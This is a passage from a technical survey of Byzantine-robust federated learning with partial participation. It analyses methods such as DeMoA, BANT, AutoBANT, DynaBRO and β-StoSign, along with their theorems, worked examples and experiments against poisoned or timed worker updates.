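- FedCM, which has worker momentum but aggregates only the sampled workers
- the heuristic of Malinovsky and colleagues, which clips changes in momentum

DeMoA reached the highest final accuracy in most settings. The two methods without clipping or stored vectors collapsed within the first epoch on CIFAR-10 at 10% participation and by the fourth epoch on MNIST at 50%. At 10% participation, Byzantine workers outnumber honest ones in about one round in 13, so such a round is almost certain to occur early in training. At 50%, this happens only about once in 2,200 rounds. Four MNIST epochs, or 120 rounds, have about a 5% chance of including such a round, so the MNIST collapse came from an unlucky draw of workers.

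It is also unclear how much damage these rounds did. The MNIST curves for the two methods stop at the first Byzantine-majority round, which suggests that the comparison counts such a round as a failure without measuring its effect. Under the mimic attack, for instance, such a round moves the model one step along a copied honest vector, which is very unlikely to ruin it.

The comparison with the clipping heuristic is more informative because that method is also meant to survive Byzantine majorities. When workers had similar data, the heuristic remained stable but was less accurate than DeMoA. When their data differed, its results varied widely between runs, and it sometimes failed completely. Otsuka and colleagues had tuned the heuristic more than the other methods, trying nine combinations of learning rate and clipping setting for it and three learning rates for each of the others.

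Otsuka and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 without attackers, using 20 honest workers, plain averaging and 50% participation. DeMoA still beat FedCM, probably in part because it averages vectors from all 20 workers in every round, while FedCM averages only about ten. The clipping heuristic had the lowest accuracy and the highest loss, which they attribute to the bias from clipping honest momentum. This explanation is consistent with the fact that a tight clipping limit prevents the server from correcting its direction. They did not test Byz-VR-MARINA-PP itself, so these results are not evidence about its performance.

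DeMoA did poorly with some aggregators. Lower participation most likely does harm by making the honest vectors more uneven, as the term α(1 − q) in the theorem's condition suggests. The paper's explanation is that the participation rate and the adversarial fraction together exceeded what those aggregators could withstand, but the Byzantine share of the aggregator's inputs is 20% at any participation rate. Bucketing may also contribute when workers' data differ, because it turns 25 vectors into 13 groups, and five attackers can spoil five of them, or 38%.

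No experiment includes an attack designed to exploit stored vectors. Otsuka and colleagues reply that the theorem holds against any attack and that mimic is a natural adaptive strategy, but they leave dedicated attacks to future work. The theorem requires a much smaller α or far fewer attackers than the experiments use, so it gives little assurance about such attacks in the experimental settings.

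### When workers rarely return

With 25 workers and 10% participation, a stored vector is on average nine rounds old. The experiment by Shejwalkar and colleagues, described earlier, sampled 50 of 34,000 clients in each of 500 rounds. At that rate, a client takes part 0.74 times on average, and 48% of clients never take part. If DeMoA ran in such a system with α = 1, nearly half of its stored vectors would still be first-round gradients of the untrained model, shrunk to about half their original length. A smaller α would shrink them less.

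The full first round is another obstacle, because contacting all 34,000 clients once takes as many reports as 680 ordinary rounds, more than the whole training run uses. Gu and colleagues also assume that every device responds in the first round, because their proof needs at least one gradient from each.

Starting with empty slots doesn't solve the problem. If the server fills them with zeros, the coordinate-wise median stays at zero until half of the clients have reported, which takes about 470 rounds in this system. If the server aggregates only the filled slots, the early rounds use ordinary small samples, which may have a Byzantine majority. This risk is negligible with 50 clients per round and very few attackers, but DeMoA is hardly necessary in that case. The difficult case is a large population with many attackers and small samples.

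Research on honest but unreliable devices has also found that very old updates can do harm. *FedSteer* (2026) describes methods that give stale updates less weight, and criticises earlier work for treating stored gradients as fixed vectors. DeMoA also reduces the weight of old vectors by shrinking them, but it cannot correct their direction, which may be wrong once the model has changed.

A separate test shows that a method with stored reports can start slowly. *SWB-DM* (Saranraj, Saranya and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea of caching from DeMoA, but its server stores each client's whole trained model without shrinking it and replaces the global model with an aggregate of all stored models. The test used CIFAR-10 and 20 clients, with 10% participation and no attackers. After ten rounds, the aggregator reached 23% accuracy with the cache and 53% without it. At this participation rate, about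 35% of clients have not yet reported after ten rounds.

Across 64 settings, training for 25 rounds instead of ten raised average accuracy by 13 percentage points with the cache, and by two to eight points for the six methods without one. With 500 clients, 10% participation and no attackers, the coordinate-wise median with a cache scored 8.6% after ten rounds, slightly worse than guessing, and 20.6% after 40. Without the cache, it reached 24.4% after ten. These experiments are a harsher test than DeMoA would face, because aggregating old models pulls the new one back towards them. DeMoA always starts its step from the current model, so stale vectors affect only the step's direction and length.

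Otsuka and colleagues can answer part of the objection with their theorem, since it holds for any positive participation rate and its residual does not depend on that rate. But the other terms become small only when qT is large, that is, when workers return many times. Their summary for a general audience mentions hospitals, phones and banks as possible participants. A network of 50 hospitals can easily meet this requirement, but a population of millions of phones cannot unless training lasts a very long time.

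### One vector per worker

The server also has to store all n vectors. ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so one vector takes up roughly 45 megabytes at standard precision. Storage for 25 workers is about one gigabyte, but it would be 1.5 terabytes for 34,000 workers and 45 terabytes for a million. The aggregator has to process all of these vectors in every round, even if all but a few have only shrunk since the last one. In the test with 500 clients, Saranraj and colleagues measured 3.36 seconds per round for the median with a cache and 0.02 seconds for the median of the 50 sampled clients.

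Otsuka and colleagues correctly point out that robust methods with full participation need as much memory as DeMoA. But operators often choose partial participation because there are too many workers for all of them to take part. Otsuka and colleagues acknowledge that memory could be a concern at scale and suggest compressing the stored vectors as future work.

MIFA can avoid storing every device's update on the server. Each device keeps its previous update and sends only the difference between that and its new one, so the server stores only the average of all updates. *Overcoming Challenges of Partial Client Participation in Federated Learning* (2025) notes that some devices may not have enough memory to keep even one update. More importantly, DeMoA cannot use this method because a robust aggregator needs the individual vectors, which it cannot recover from their average.

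*FedVARP* (2022), another method that stores each client's latest update, has a variant that saves memory by dividing the clients into clusters and keeping one vector per cluster. In DeMoA, clustering would bring back the weakness of bucketing, since a single Byzantine worker could corrupt its whole cluster's vector. If 10% of workers were Byzantine, random clusters of ten would contain at least one Byzantine worker about 65% of the time, so attackers would influence most of the aggregator's inputs.

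## Weighting workers by a trusted test loss: BANT

The methods so far all need honest workers to outnumber Byzantine ones in each sample, in the occasional large rounds, or in the server's store of past reports. A server with some trusted data can work without such a majority because it can test each report directly. If a step along a report lowers the loss on the trusted data, the report is probably useful, whoever sent it.

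Zeno, which Cong Xie, Oluwasanmi Koyejo and Indranil Gupta published in 2019, ranks reports by roughly this test, drops the b lowest and averages the rest. In *FLTrust* (2020), the server computes its own update on a small clean dataset and gives more weight to reports that point in a similar direction. In *Trial and Trust* (2025), Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues combined Zeno's test with weights like those of FLTrust. They called the result BANT, short for "Byzantine antidote", and published the paper's conference version in 2026 as *Bant*.

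### Scores from the drop in trial loss

The server keeps N trusted examples. The average loss on them, f̂, is the trial loss. In each round of BANT:

1. Every honest worker sends a stochastic gradient g_i computed at the current model x.
2. For each report, the server calculates how much a step along that report alone would lower the trial loss: θ_i = f̂(x) − f̂(x − γg_i).
3. It sets negative values of θ_i to zero and divides by their sum, which gives each worker a score s_i. If no report lowers the trial loss, every score is 1/n.
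4. It updates each worker's weight to (1 − β)·w_i + β·s_i, where β is between 0 and 1.
5. It moves the model to x − γ·Σ w_i g_i, leaving out every report that would not lower the trial loss.

The running average in step 4 keeps an honest worker from losing all its weight at once when its noisy gradient raises the loss by chance. But it also lets Byzantine workers keep some of their old weight, so step 5 excludes harmful reports again.

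Suppose the model has one parameter, the trial loss is x²/2, x is 10 and γ is 0.1. The honest worker sends the true gradient, 10. One Byzantine worker reverses it, and another sends 1 to slow training. The table uses β = 1, so old weights have no effect. Its last column shows AutoBANT, the second variant.

| Report | Trial loss after a step along it | Drop from 50 | BANT weight | AutoBANT weight |
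|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, 10 | 40.5 | 9.5 | 0.905 | 1 |
| Byzantine, −10 | 60.5 | −10.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Byzantine, 1 | 49.005 | 0.995 | 0.095 | 0 |

BANT moves the model to 9.09, close to the 9 that the honest gradient alone would give. Using the median of the reports, which is 1, would move it only to 9.9. If both attackers sent −10, the median would move the model away from the minimum, to 11, while BANT would move it to 9. In the original example, with β = 0.5 and equal starting weights, BANT moves the model less, to 9.36.

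### AutoBANT: choosing the best mixture

AutoBANT does not score the reports separately. It looks for the mixture with the lowest trial loss after the step:

minimise f̂(x − γ·Σ w_i g_i) over weights w_i ≥ 0 that sum to 1

The server solves this approximately by mirror descent. It starts with initial weights, then repeatedly scales up the weights of reports that would further lower the trial loss and normalizes all the weights to sum to one.

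This method can withstand a Byzantine majority because one of the permitted mixtures gives equal weight to the honest reports and none to the others. The server does not know which mixture that is, but the mixture with the lowest trial loss must do at least as well. Each step therefore lowers the trial loss at least as much as averaging the honest reports would, apart from the error of the approximate solution. This holds for any number of Byzantine reports, as long as at least one report is honest.

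BANT's guarantee is more limited because it requires a convex trial loss. For example, the non-convex loss (x² − 1)² has minima at −1 and 1. If the model is at 0.5 and two attackers send reports that lead exactly to these minima, both reports pass the test and get equal weight. The combined step then leads to 0, where the loss is 1, up from 0.56. AutoBANT tests the combined step, so it would choose one of the minima.

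These tests add computation on the server. With ten reports and 500 trial examples, BANT computes 5,500 per-example losses each round. AutoBANT computes a gradient on all 500 examples at each step of mirror descent, or 37,500 per-example gradients over 75 steps. In Molodtsov and colleagues' image experiments without attackers, a round took 18 seconds with plain averaging, 29 with BANT and 49 with AutoBANT. When the server samples workers, the added computation depends on the number of reports in a round, not on the total number of workers.

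### What the theorems guarantee

The theorems assume that every honest worker's true gradient satisfies

‖∇f_i(x) − ∇f(x)‖² ≤ ζ_max² + ω²·‖∇f(x)‖²

with ω² at most 1/12. The trial data must come from a source that meets the same condition, so the server in effect holds the data of one more honest worker. Let e_N bound the squared error in the trial gradient that comes from having only N examples from that source. Let G be the smallest number of honest workers in any round, F̂₀ the initial trial loss minus its minimum, and ε the error in solving for the weights. For smooth non-convex losses and γ ≤ 1/(13L), AutoBANT satisfies

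(1/T) · Σ E‖∇f(x_t)‖² ≤ 4F̂₀/(γT) + 6Lγσ²/G + 3ζ_max² + 4e_N + 4ε/γ

For convex trial losses, BANT's bound is similar but lacks the last term. Its first term is larger by a factor of n/(βG), and its noise term is not divided by G. With three honest workers among ten and β = 0.5, that factor is 6.7. If the trial loss is strongly convex, BANT's excess trial loss shrinks geometrically to a residual of order (ζ_max² + e_N + Lγσ²)/μ.

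The coefficient of ζ_max² should be larger than 3, because the terms in the proofs add up to about 6.5 at the largest permitted step size and ω. The conference version also prints 2e_N for AutoBANT where the proof gives 4e_N, and it drops ε by assuming an exact solution.

That assumption matters in long runs. Removing the gradient noise requires γ to shrink as 1/√T, so for a fixed ε the term 4ε/γ grows as √T. To keep that term constant, ε must shrink in proportion to γ. Since mirror descent needs on the order of (log n)/ε² steps, the number of steps per round would then grow in proportion to T. This count also assumes a convex trial loss, which neural networks do not have.

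The residual 3ζ_max² + 4e_N does not depend on the adversarial fraction, so it remains even when every worker is honest. It is also no better than the bound the server could get without the workers. If the server trained only on the trial data until the trial gradient was zero, the squared gradient of the true loss would be at most 2ζ_max² + 2e_N when ω = 0. The theorems therefore show that attackers cannot ruin training, but not that the workers' data improve the final model.

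Some error of order ζ_max² is unavoidable once half the workers are Byzantine. Suppose the server's own loss is x²/2, and half the workers report gradients of x²/2 + ζx while the other half report gradients of x²/2 − ζx. The server cannot tell which half is honest, because both differ from its own data by the same amount. Whatever x it stops at, the true gradient is at least ζ in absolute value in one of the two cases.

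### The error from a small trial set

Molodtsov and colleagues show that e_N is of order 1/N, up to logarithms, for models in a bounded region. This rate omits a dependence on the number of parameters d, by which the proof multiplies the error at one step. For ResNet-18 with 500 trial examples, d/N is about 22,000, so the bound can't be used to judge how many examples a large network needs.

The proof is so cautious because the server uses the same examples in every round. The model adapts to them, so a low trial loss may partly reflect overfitting, and the bound has to hold for every model that training might reach. Zeno draws new trial examples in each round, but the scores of the reports it selects are still biased upwards, because it selects them for doing well on those same examples. According to Molodtsov and colleagues, Zeno's convergence proof does not account for this bias.

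### Partial participation and rounds without honest workers

A separate theorem covers AutoBANT when only some workers take part. Any set of workers can take part in a round as long as at least one is honest, and the honest worker can change from round to round. The bound is the same as before, except that G is the smallest number of honest participants in any round. The theorem allows ω² up to 1/4, but its proof only works up to about 1/12.

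This condition is much easier to meet than an honest majority. The chance that a random sample of C workers is entirely Byzantine is at most δ^C. To avoid such a sample in all T rounds with probability 1 − η, it is enough to sample

C ≥ ln(T/η) / ln(1/δ)

For 500 rounds and a success probability of 0.99, that means 5 workers at δ = 10% and 12 at δ = 40%, compared with FedRo's thresholds of 26 and 601. Even with 90% of the population Byzantine, 103 workers are enough. But in all three cases, the round with the fewest honest workers will usually have only two or three, so G is small and the theorem guarantees little noise reduction from averaging.

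In the system of 20 workers, five of them Byzantine, a sample of four is entirely Byzantine in about 0.1% of rounds. Over 1,000 rounds, the chance of at least one such sample is 64%. Suppose this happens when the model in the earlier example is at 10, and all four workers send −1,000,000. BANT rejects every report and leaves the model at 10. AutoBANT cannot reject them all because its weights must sum to one, so the model moves to 100,010.

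The server can prevent this by adding a gradient computed on its own data to the reports. In the example, this gradient would be 10, receive all the weight, and move the model to 9. Molodtsov and colleagues count the server as a device in the theorem's condition, so the condition holds in every round. However, a later remark requires an honest client among the participants. Adding a report of zero would also work, because AutoBANT could then leave the model where it is.

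### Experiments with Byzantine majorities

Molodtsov and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, 500 trial images and 200 rounds. The clients held similar data and trained for one local epoch per round, and both variants scaled gradients as the Adam optimiser does. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, where random guessing would score 10. The "mixing" column is centered clipping after nearest-neighbour mixing.

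| Attack and Byzantine share | BANT | AutoBANT | Mixing | Zeno | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4 | 90.6 | 91.5 | 91.0 | 76.7 |
| Flipped labels, 50% | 86.1 | 88.4 | 88.7 | 15.6 | 69.4 |
| Reversed signs, 40% | 85.6 | 83.9 | 82.3 | 83.8 | 25.4 |
| Reversed signs, 60% | 84.6 | 78.3 | 9.8 | 41.0 | 10.0 |
| Random gradients, 50% | 84.6 | 89.8 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| "Fall of empires", 50% | 75.1 | 84.7 | 92.3 | 10.0 | 51.9 |
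| "Fall of empires", 70% | 72.5 | 66.6 | 10.1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| "A little is enough", 40% | 85.6 | 88.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

BANT and AutoBANT kept working at attacker shares where the other methods fell to chance accuracy. 500 images are far too few to train such a classifier to 85%, so the workers' data clearly helped, even though the theorems do not guarantee it. Trusted data were less useful in the milder tests. With "fall of empires" at 50%, plain averaging reached 83.2%, more than BANT. The attackers send the honest mean multiplied by −0.5, so the overall average still points in the same direction as the honest mean.

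Some of the comparisons are weak. Zeno dropped only three reports per round, while four to seven clients attacked. Byz-VR-MARINA scored 10% even without attackers, so its results under attack don't measure its robustness. Molodtsov and colleagues attribute FLTrust's failures to its reliance on an honest majority, but *FLTrust* reports good results against large fractions of malicious clients, and the method's rule should give no weight to a reversed update.

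The medical test, which is closer to a real application, used electrocardiograms from five hospitals. The trial data were 100 recordings from PTB-XL, a public dataset collected elsewhere. The score was the geometric mean of sensitivity and specificity for detecting atrial fibrillation. BANT scored between 0.94 and 0.96 under every attack, including one in which four of the five hospitals were Byzantine. AutoBANT fell to 0.79 with flipped labels and 0.74 with reversed signs. Zeno did badly when it dropped two reports but scored about 0.95 when it dropped three, so much of BANT's advantage here is that it does not need to know the number of attackers.

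AutoBANT was also sensitive to its settings. It failed with 100 trial images on CIFAR-10, while BANT remained stable. Under the "a little is enough" attack, AutoBANT's accuracy rose from 56.5% with 15 steps of mirror descent to 83.3% with 60, then fell to 71.5% with 75. Molodtsov and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting to one client. However, accuracy under the same attack was 88.2% in the main results, which also used 75 steps, so the outcome seems to vary a good deal between runs.

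None of these experiments tests partial participation. A further run split CIFAR-10 among 100 clients, but it did not sample them either.

### When the trial data leave something out

Trial data protect the model only where they resemble the honest workers' data. Suppose the true loss is x²/2 + y²/2, but nothing in the trial data depends on y, so the trial loss is x²/2. A Byzantine report with the correct x-component and a y-component of one million then lowers the trial loss as much as an honest report does. With one honest worker and one such attacker, BANT gives them equal weight, and at γ = 0.1 the attacker moves y by 50,000 in one round. The trial loss also gives AutoBANT no basis for favoring either report.

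The theorems exclude this example because the gap between the trial gradient and the true gradient grows with y, but they allow a version in which the slope along y never exceeds ζ_max. Attackers could then push y further in every round and raise the true loss without limit, while the squared gradient stayed within the guaranteed 3ζ_max². Backdoor attacks exploit the same kind of gap, since ordinary trial data do not contain the trigger, but the experiments do not test one.

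If the trial data are public, an attacker can also fit them closely, lower the trial loss by more than any honest worker does, and so receive most of the weight for a report that harms the model on other data. The attacks in the experiments were not designed to exploit the trial loss.

BANT can also exclude gradients from honest workers. If a rare disease is missing from the trial data, a clinic that treats mostly that disease may send gradients that do not lower the trial loss. BANT then excludes them, so the model learns little about the disease from that clinic. Molodtsov and colleagues criticise Zeno and similar methods for requiring the server to hold a representative sample of all workers' data, which they consider unrealistic and bad for privacy. Their assumption is weaker because it allows a difference of ζ_max, but the guaranteed error grows with the square of that difference.

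## Adversaries that change identity or choose their rounds

The standard adversary controls the same workers throughout training, and which of them take part in each round is random. Real faults and attacks can be less regular. A software update may open a security hole on one phone and close it on another, and a machine with failing hardware may work only on some days. An attacker may also switch between workers to avoid detection, or wait for rounds in which few honest workers are present.

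### How switching defeats momentum

Changes of identity do the most harm to methods with a long memory. Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024) demonstrate this in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* with an attack on worker momentum. Only one of three workers is Byzantine at a time. If new gradients have weight α, momentum averages over about 1/α rounds, so the attacker controls each worker for 1/(3α) rounds before moving to the next, or about 33 rounds when α = 0.01.

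When the attacker returns to the first worker, that worker's momentum still contains at least 48% of the error injected earlier. From the second cycle on, all three momentum vectors are wrong in the same direction, by an amount the attacker can choose freely. No aggregator can correct this, because all its inputs are corrupted. In a simulation with two parameters and 3,000 rounds, the final error grew with the strength of the attack when the attacker moved between workers, but not when the same worker was Byzantine throughout.

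DeMoA's stored vectors would take even longer to recover, about 1/(αq) rounds. Methods that first identify the Byzantine workers and then train without them also rely on stable identities. *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* (2026) proposes such a method but leaves open whether repeated detection would work against workers whose behaviour changes.

### DynaBRO: the effect of a large batch at a small average cost

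Dorfman and colleagues' own method, DynaBRO, carries no gradients over from earlier rounds. It reduces the bias that attackers can hide in gradient noise by averaging many gradients at the current model. With batches of N gradients, that bias is of order σ√(δ/N). Batches of about T gradients would make it small enough, but each worker would then compute about T² gradients over T rounds. DynaBRO achieves the same average bias with about log₂ T gradients per round, using multi-level Monte Carlo, a technique that adds occasional, expensive corrections to a cheap estimate. Each round has four steps:

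1. The server draws a number J, which is 1 with probability ½, 2 with probability ¼, and so on.
2. Each honest worker computes 2^J stochastic gradients at the current model. It reports the first one, the average of the first half, and the average of all of them.
3. The server applies a robust aggregator to each of the three sets of reports, which gives ĝ_0, ĝ_{J−1} and ĝ_J.
4. The server steps against ĝ_0 + 2^J·(ĝ_J − ĝ_{J−1}). If 2^J exceeds T, it uses ĝ_0 alone, and workers need only one gradient.

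The factor 2^J cancels the probability of drawing J, so on average the corrections add up to (ĝ_1 − ĝ_0) + (ĝ_2 − ĝ_1) + …, where all but the first and last terms cancel. The average estimate equals the aggregate for the largest batch, which contains at least T/2 gradients per worker.

Suppose the true gradient is 1, T is 1,000, and attackers can raise the aggregate by 0.3/√N when the batch size is N. The estimate ĝ_0, which uses a batch size of 1, is then 1.3.

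| J | Chance | Gradients per worker | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 25% | 4 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 8 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 6.25% | 16 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.2% | 512 | −1.51 |

Averaged over all values of J, the estimate is 1.013, so the bias has fallen from 0.3 to 0.013. Single estimates can be far off, but their variance grows only with log T. Workers compute about nine gradients per round on average, but the number varies widely. In about two of the 1,000 rounds, every worker has to compute 512, and the server has to wait for them.

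### The fail-safe filter

The calculation assumes that the set of Byzantine workers stays the same within a round. If the attacker moves between workers during the round, it can corrupt one gradient in every worker's batch while controlling only a minority of workers at any time. The workers' averages then have no honest majority, and the factor 2^J magnifies the error.

DynaBRO therefore checks the correction before using it. In an undisturbed round, ĝ_J and ĝ_{J−1} are both close to the true gradient, and the distance between them shrinks as batches grow. The server drops the correction and uses ĝ_0 alone if

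‖ĝ_J − ĝ_{J−1}‖ > (1 + √2)·K·σ_max·√(κ′/2^J)

Here σ_max is a strict limit on the noise in any single gradient, κ′ is 2κ + 1/n, and K² is 8·ln(16n²T). The filter wrongly drops a correction with probability at most 1/(2nT). A change of identity later in the round cannot affect the fallback ĝ_0, because it uses only one gradient per worker.

### The guarantees and their constants

Let T_d be the number of rounds in which identities change while workers are computing. For smooth non-convex losses, the average squared gradient is at most, up to constants and logarithms,

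σ_max·√(LF₀κ′/T) + (LF₀ + σ_max²κ′)/T + σ_max²κ′·T_d/T

For convex losses, the server keeps the model inside a bounded region of diameter D. The excess loss of the average model is then at most of order

D·σ_max·√(κ′/T) + LD²/T + D·σ_max·√κ′·T_d/T

Neither bound has a residual error as long as T_d grows more slowly than T. If T_d is at most of order √T, the last term does not slow convergence, so the rate is the same as with fixed identities. Beyond that, the error bound grows in proportion to T_d.

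The constants are too large for the bounds to be useful at realistic run lengths. One example has 20 workers, five of them Byzantine, with the lowest possible κ, L = σ_max = 1, F₀ = 10 and 10,000 rounds. Even with no identity changes, the non-convex bound is about 17, while smoothness alone guarantees that the squared gradient at the starting point is at most 20. The term with T_d exceeds the first term after about five disturbed rounds, far fewer than √T = 100.

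A second version of DynaBRO averages the reports that lie close to a central one and adapts its step size during training. It does not need the value of δ, and its error depends on δ² + 1/n instead of κ′. However, it still needs the noise limit σ_max, and it tolerates fewer disturbed rounds.

### Does a new sample every round use up the allowance?

T_d counts only rounds in which the set of honest workers changes between the first gradient and the last, although the abstract describes the allowance as a limit on identity changes "across rounds". If the server draws a random sample at the start of each round and keeps it until all reports have arrived, T_d is zero and sampling uses none of the allowance, however much the samples differ. As Dorfman and colleagues point out, the analysis without the filter already covers changes between rounds. The attack on momentum also switches only between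 rounds, so it doesn't use the allowance either.

DynaBRO's result does not contradict the proof that no algorithm can guarantee reaching the optimum if different workers can be Byzantine in each round. In a DynaBRO round, each worker may compute up to T gradients while the set of Byzantine workers stays fixed, so the amount of noise attackers can exploit varies between rounds.

Workers that drop out or turn Byzantine partway through a round use up the allowance. The longest rounds are the most exposed to these changes, since a round with J = 9 requires 256 times as many gradients as one with J = 1.

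The assumption of an honest majority in every round is a more serious obstacle to sampling. In the system of 20 workers, about a quarter of samples of four violate it. The fail-safe filter does not help, because a Byzantine majority can send the same vector v in every report, making ĝ_0, ĝ_{J−1} and ĝ_J all equal to v. The correction is then zero, and the server takes a step in the direction −v. In the convex version the model can move no further than D, but the non-convex version has no such limit.

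A server could make such rounds unlikely by combining DynaBRO with the sample sizes that Allouah and colleagues calculate for FedRo. With identical data, the combination would also remove the noise term in FedRo's residual error.

When data differ across workers, an aggregator's error no longer shrinks to zero as batches grow. Attackers can make ĝ_J and ĝ_{J−1} differ by an amount of order √κ·ζ at any batch size, and the server multiplies this difference by 2^J. Dorfman and colleagues say that applying their method directly to such data gives suboptimal bounds, and they leave the problem to future work.

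The experiments compared methods at equal numbers of gradient computations. In the first, on MNIST, eight of 17 workers were Byzantine at any time and reversed the signs of their gradients. A new random set of eight took over every K rounds. DynaBRO's accuracy was stable from K = 5 up to a set that never changed. Momentum that averaged about 100 gradients failed at K = 100, but momentum that averaged about ten still worked well at K = 20.

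In the second experiment, on CIFAR-10, 25 workers turned Byzantine at random for 10 or 50 rounds at a time, with up to 18 Byzantine at once. Momentum did slightly better when few workers were Byzantine, and DynaBRO did much better when there were more, even though some rounds had a Byzantine majority. These results go beyond the theorem, but they don't test the fail-safe filter, because Dorfman and colleagues switched it off. The server also didn't sample workers.

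### One vote per coordinate

Another way to survive a Byzantine majority is to let workers send so little that no message can do much harm. Xiang and Su (2023), in *Distributed Non-Convex Optimization with One-Bit Compressors on Heterogeneous Data*, have each worker send a single bit per parameter. Their algorithm, β-StoSign, allows up to B Byzantine workers in each round, possibly different ones each time. A round runs as follows:

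1. Each worker takes part independently with probability q.
2. An honest participant averages m stochastic gradients and clips each coordinate g to the range from −λ to λ.
3. For each coordinate, it sends +1 with probability (λ + β + g)/(2λ + 2β), and −1 otherwise.
4. The server takes a majority vote on each coordinate.
5. Every parameter moves by a fixed step η against the winning sign.

The extra randomness β makes it harder to infer a worker's data from its messages. With λ = 1 and β = 0, a worker whose gradient coordinate is 0.2 votes +1 with probability 0.6. Its average vote is 0.2, so the votes preserve information about the coordinate's size that plain signs would lose.

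Randomizing the signs matters when workers have different data. Suppose three workers have gradients of −1, −1 and 4, with a mean of 2/3. A majority vote on the plain signs always gives −1, which is wrong because the mean is positive. With randomized signs and λ = 4, the third worker always votes +1 and each of the others does so with probability 3/8, so the majority is right about 61% of the time. With many workers, the random errors average out.

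A Byzantine worker has one vote, like any other worker. Even if every participant in a round is Byzantine, the model moves at most η√d in that round, where d is the number of parameters. With Xiang and Su's step size η = 1/√(dT), where T is the number of rounds, this limit is 0.01 per round for a run of 10,000 rounds. A single bad round can therefore undo about one honest round of progress.

### Knowing who is absent

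Xiang and Su distinguish two adversaries. One chooses which workers to corrupt without knowing who will be absent, and the other chooses after finding out. Suppose there are 1,000 workers, about 100 take part in each round, and the adversary can corrupt 60 per round. If it chooses without knowing who will be absent, about six of its workers are present, and it has about 6% of the vote. If it knows who is absent, it can corrupt 60 of the 100 participants and have a majority in every round.

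The theorem assumes that no coordinate of any worker's true gradient exceeds a known limit, which must be below λ. For any constant c below 3/5, it bounds the expected sum of the absolute values of the gradient's coordinates by

(1/c)·[(F₀ + L/2)·√(d/T) + 2d·E]

The residual E is the sum of three errors:

| Source of error | Size |
|---|---|
| Randomness in votes and gradients | of order (λ + β)/(q√n) + σ/√(nm) |
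| Clipping of noisy gradients | 2(λ + β)·e^(−m/2) for noise with light tails |
| Byzantine votes, if the adversary knows who is absent | 2(λ + β)·B/(qn) |
| Byzantine votes, if it does not | 3(λ + β)·B/n |

Only one of the last two rows applies. The main theorem omits the factor 2d from the first error, but the detailed versions in the appendix include it.

The last row requires B to exceed (2/q²)·ln(6/c), which is about 500 workers for q = 10% and c = ½. With fewer workers, the proof uses the larger error for both adversaries. Xiang and Su suggest that this condition may be an artefact of their analysis.

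None of these errors shrinks with T, and most of them remain even if all workers have identical data. Near the optimum, each honest vote is almost as likely to be −1 as +1, so a few Byzantine votes can decide the result. If β = 0 and 100 honest workers each have a gradient coordinate of 0.01λ, their votes add up to only 1 on average, and five attackers can lower that to −4.

The guarantee is meaningful only in very large systems. Every coordinate of the true gradient is below λ, so the quantity the theorem bounds is always below dλ. At q = 10%, the theorem improves on this trivial bound only with more than about 32,000 workers. It also requires fewer than 1.5% of the workers to be Byzantine if the adversary knows who is absent, or fewer than 10% if it does not.

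Xiang and Su tested β-StoSign on MNIST with 100 workers, 20 of them Byzantine in each round. It did better than Krum, the geometric median and centered clipping without momentum under three attacks. However, the attackers could corrupt only their gradients, and had to convert them to votes honestly. This ruled out a stronger attack, in which they vote against the honest majority on every coordinate.

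### When Byzantine workers turn up more often

An adversary can benefit from low participation by keeping its own devices online while honest ones come and go. It doesn't have to corrupt new devices in each round.

Random sampling limits an attacker mainly by giving it few chances to send harmful updates. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) gives the example of a server that samples a few thousand devices from hundreds of millions, and so is unlikely to select the same one twice. An attacker with one device would therefore rarely take part, while an attacker that can take part continuously can also adapt its updates as training progresses.

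Let q_B be the probability that a Byzantine worker takes part in a round and q_H the probability for an honest worker. Maric and Abbas, in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, give the Byzantine share among participants as

δ_active = B·q_B / (B·q_B + (n − B)·q_H)

This is the expected number of Byzantine participants divided by the expected number of participants, so the share still varies from round to round. Suppose 100 of 1,000 workers are Byzantine, and honest workers join 2% of rounds while Byzantine workers join 20%. The average round then has 18 honest and 20 Byzantine participants, a Byzantine share of 53%.

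For a given δ, the Byzantine share of participants, δ_active, depends only on the ratio q_B/q_H. Byzantine workers make up half of the participants when this ratio is (1 − δ)/δ, which is 3 for δ = 25%, 9 for 10% and 99 for 1%. The table shows how the ratio would affect FedRo's sample size for δ = 10%, 500 rounds and a success probability of 0.99, if each place in the sample were independently Byzantine with probability δ_active.

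| q_B/q_H | Byzantine share of participants | Workers needed per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 26 |
| 2 | 18% | 50 |
| 3 | 25% | 87 |
| 5 | 36% | 289 |
| 9 | 50% | no sample is large enough |

Attackers are overrepresented among the devices currently online, so a server that samples uniformly from those devices still selects a disproportionate number of attackers. Sampling uniformly from the whole population would avoid this, but only if the server could wait for every device it selected.

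If the server has a fixed number of places per round, the attackers' share can never exceed B/C. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020) notes this limit in experiments that made malicious participants more likely than honest ones to be selected. When a round has far more places than there are malicious participants, being available more often helps them little. Otherwise, availability mattered most in late rounds. The model could recover within a few rounds if malicious participation fell sharply, so an attacker does best to be present near the end of training.

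### Attacking only in small rounds

An attacker can do even better by choosing which rounds to attack. Maric and Abbas argue that it gains by staying inactive when many honest workers are present and acting when few are. In satellite networks, the attacker can predict when few will be present, because orbits determine which devices are in range. All of Maric and Abbas's simulations use random participation, so they did not simulate this strategy, but simple arithmetic shows its effect.

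Suppose a system has 190 honest workers and ten Byzantine ones. In nine rounds out of ten, each honest worker joins with probability 30%, so about 57 take part. In the tenth, each joins with probability 2%, so about four do. If all ten Byzantine workers join, they make up about 15% of a large round but about 72% of a small one, which lets them control the result of any median.

Attackers who join only small rounds take part in 10% of rounds, compared with about 27% for the average honest worker, and send about 2% of reports. One defence proposed by Maric and Abbas limits the influence of workers that take part unusually often, but it would not affect these attackers because they take part less often than honest workers.

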